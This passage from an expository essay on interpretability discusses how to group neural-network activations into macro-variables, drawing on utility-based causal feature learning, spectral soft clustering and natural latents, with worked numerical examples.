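The main difficulty is deciding how many numbers to keep. Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of about seven in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that a few directions carry most of the influence of small changes. But weaker directions still have some influence, so keeping seven and dropping the eighth is also an arbitrary cut unless influence falls sharply between them. Their figure also describes small changes around individual activations. The important directions can differ between activations, so seven numbers may not be enough to describe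 the whole space.

Dropping a weak direction does less harm than drawing a boundary between classes, because it adds a small error everywhere instead of giving different values to almost identical activations on either side of the boundary. Where a network has stable regions, the values of a continuous macro-variable cluster, and class names can serve as shorthand for the clusters.

A continuous macro-variable may also be harder to explain in words than a short list of states, which is one reason causal feature learning looks for such lists.

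### Letting a purpose set the classes

Sometimes a decision provides a boundary that the effects do not. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) gives the example of someone deciding whether to smoke and which brand. The example includes the probability of dying at different ages for each choice, and the person's utility for each combination of choice and age. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its utilities weighted by these probabilities.

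| Choice | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772.00 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729.32 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947.05 |

The two brands differ by 0.002 in the youngest and oldest groups and by 0.004 in one of the others. The causal partition requires exact equality, so it puts them in separate classes. Kinney and Watson consider this a mistake, because for most purposes the useful distinction is between smoking and not smoking.

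They propose instead that two choices are equivalent if both give the highest possible expected utility or if neither does. This puts "nothing" in one class and the two brands in the other. The relation is exactly transitive because it comes from a function with two values, "best" and "not best".

Kinney and Watson also use utilities to group outcomes. In the table, dying before 50 always has the same probability as dying at 90 or later, so causal feature learning would merge these two outcomes. Their method merges outcomes only if the person values them equally under every choice, so it keeps an early death separate from a late one.

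The partition of choices is stable as long as the best choice has a clearly higher expected utility than the others. The expected utility of "Nothing" is about 175 higher than that of the next-best choice, so "Nothing" remains the best if no expected utility changes by more than 87. When the top two choices have nearly equal expected utilities, a tiny change can reverse their order and alter the classes.

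The relation also discards most of the differences between the remaining choices. If we added a fourth choice with an expected utility of 1,947.04, it would share a class with the other brand, worth about 218 less, rather than with "nothing", worth 0.01 more. If a researcher wanted the largest effect from the activations a to e, the classes would be {e} and {a, b, c, d}. The second class contains effects from 0.00 to 0.24, so it is useless for predicting a patch's effect.

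One could keep near-ties together by counting every choice within some margin of the best as good enough. This also gives exactly two classes, but it needs a threshold. With a margin of 200, Marlboro is grouped with "nothing" and the other brand is not, so the two brands are separated again.

In this example, a gap in the distances would have been enough to group the brands. The total variation distance between their distributions is 0.004, and the smallest distance from either to "nothing" is 0.246. Any tolerance from 0.004 up to 0.246 therefore gives the class of smokers, whatever the person prefers.

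The algorithm that Kinney and Watson use in practice doesn't remove the threshold either. It estimates the expected utility of each state and then groups the estimates with an ordinary clustering method. They applied it to the El Niño data with a utility that strongly favoured sea temperatures near 26°C, and set it to find four classes of winds and four of temperatures. They judged that only one wind pattern stood out, an extreme version of the westerly winds that cause El Niño.

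They anticipate the objection that such a method only returns the interests someone put into it. They reply that scientific discovery, including the discovery of a system's large-scale states, always depends on goals. This is partly true of patching too, because a researcher already chooses which effect to measure. The reply is most convincing when the purpose exists independently of the analysis. If a company blocks any output that a filter scores above 0.5, then 0.5 is a real boundary for anyone studying what users see. That boundary still separates nearly equal scores such as 0.499 and 0.501, because the filter treats them differently.

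### Degrees of membership

Graded membership lets an activation belong partly to several groups. The blog post Fruit of Preterition proposes a spectral method for finding such groups in a neural network, though it reports no experiments. The method starts from a measure of how training on one example affects another, rather than from patching, but the mathematics works for any measure of similarity, including one based on effect distances.

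1. Set up a random walk that moves between items, with more similar items being more likely destinations.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the walk's table of transition probabilities. The largest is always 1, and there is another close to 1 for each additional group that the walk rarely leaves.
3. Look for a gap in the eigenvalues, and take the number above it as the number of groups.
4. Use the corresponding eigenvectors to give each item a degree of membership in each group. The degrees are never negative and add up to 1.

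On activations, the walk moves with equal probability to any activation whose effect is within ε = 0.10 of the current one's, including the current activation. For the effects 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.53, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The clear gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups, and every activation belongs fully to one of them.

For a to e, the eigenvalues are about 1, 0.83, 0.43, 0 and −0.26. The drops after the second and third are nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.43, so the method does not clearly separate the data into either two groups or three. This indicates that the data have no natural division. If we choose two groups anyway, the degrees of membership in the first are 1 for a, 0.83 for b, 0.50 for c, 0.17 for d and 0 for e.

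These degrees don't change when a second measurement moves c from 0.15 to 0.17, because the same pairs still have nearly the same effect. They do depend on ε, because changing which pairs are related changes the walk. A similarity measure that fades gradually with distance avoids this sudden change, but the researcher must choose how quickly it fades. When the gap in the eigenvalues is small, slight changes in the data can also change the eigenvectors considerably.

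Degrees of membership, like degrees of truth in the sorites paradox, don't assign each activation to a single class. With two groups, the degree of membership in the first determines the degree in the second, so the method produces one continuous macro-variable that runs from 0 to 1. With k groups, it produces k − 1 such variables.

*Fruit of Preterition* also considers grouping states by the futures they predict, which is closer to effect equivalence. A walk built this way generally behaves differently when run backwards, so the standard method does not apply. The post suggests a generalisation that would apply.

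### Latent variables that many parts share

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell start with a system of several parts and look for a hidden variable, or latent, that satisfies two conditions. Under mediation, the parts are independent of one another once the latent's value is known. Under redundancy, each part on its own determines that value. Their main example is a gas at equilibrium, divided into widely separated chunks. Every chunk has the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another.

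The approximate version of redundancy allows each part to leave at most ε of uncertainty (entropy) about the latent. This ε doesn't cause transitivity to fail, because it limits the uncertainty about one variable and isn't used to decide whether two states are the same. According to *Natural Latents*, such variables guarantee that people with different models of a system can translate between their concepts, and without further restrictions, they are the only variables that do. If so, they would depend less on the choice of model than classes from a clustering algorithm do.

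If the latent is continuous, the condition has to apply to a rounded value, because a chunk of gas that fixes the temperature only approximately leaves the exact temperature with infinite entropy. Suppose each chunk fixes the temperature to within 0.01 degrees and we round to whole degrees. Rounding introduces cuts, but the rounded value is uncertain only when the temperature is close to a cut, which happens in about 2% of cases. The uncertainty in those cases is at most one bit, so the average is at most about 0.02 bits.

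For a neural network, the parts could be the activations at different token positions in a long text. Each may reveal the text's language, so the language could satisfy redundancy. It would probably fail mediation, because the activations also share a topic and a style, which the language doesn't determine. A latent that included the topic and style might satisfy mediation but fail redundancy, since a single token often reveals neither.

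A latent that met both conditions might still not be a macro-variable in the causal sense. Effect equivalence depends on how patching an activation changes the output, but the conditions concern only the probabilities of states that occur together. For example, several positions could encode the language of a text even if later layers read it from only one. Patching the others would then leave the output unchanged, even though each encodes the language perfectly.
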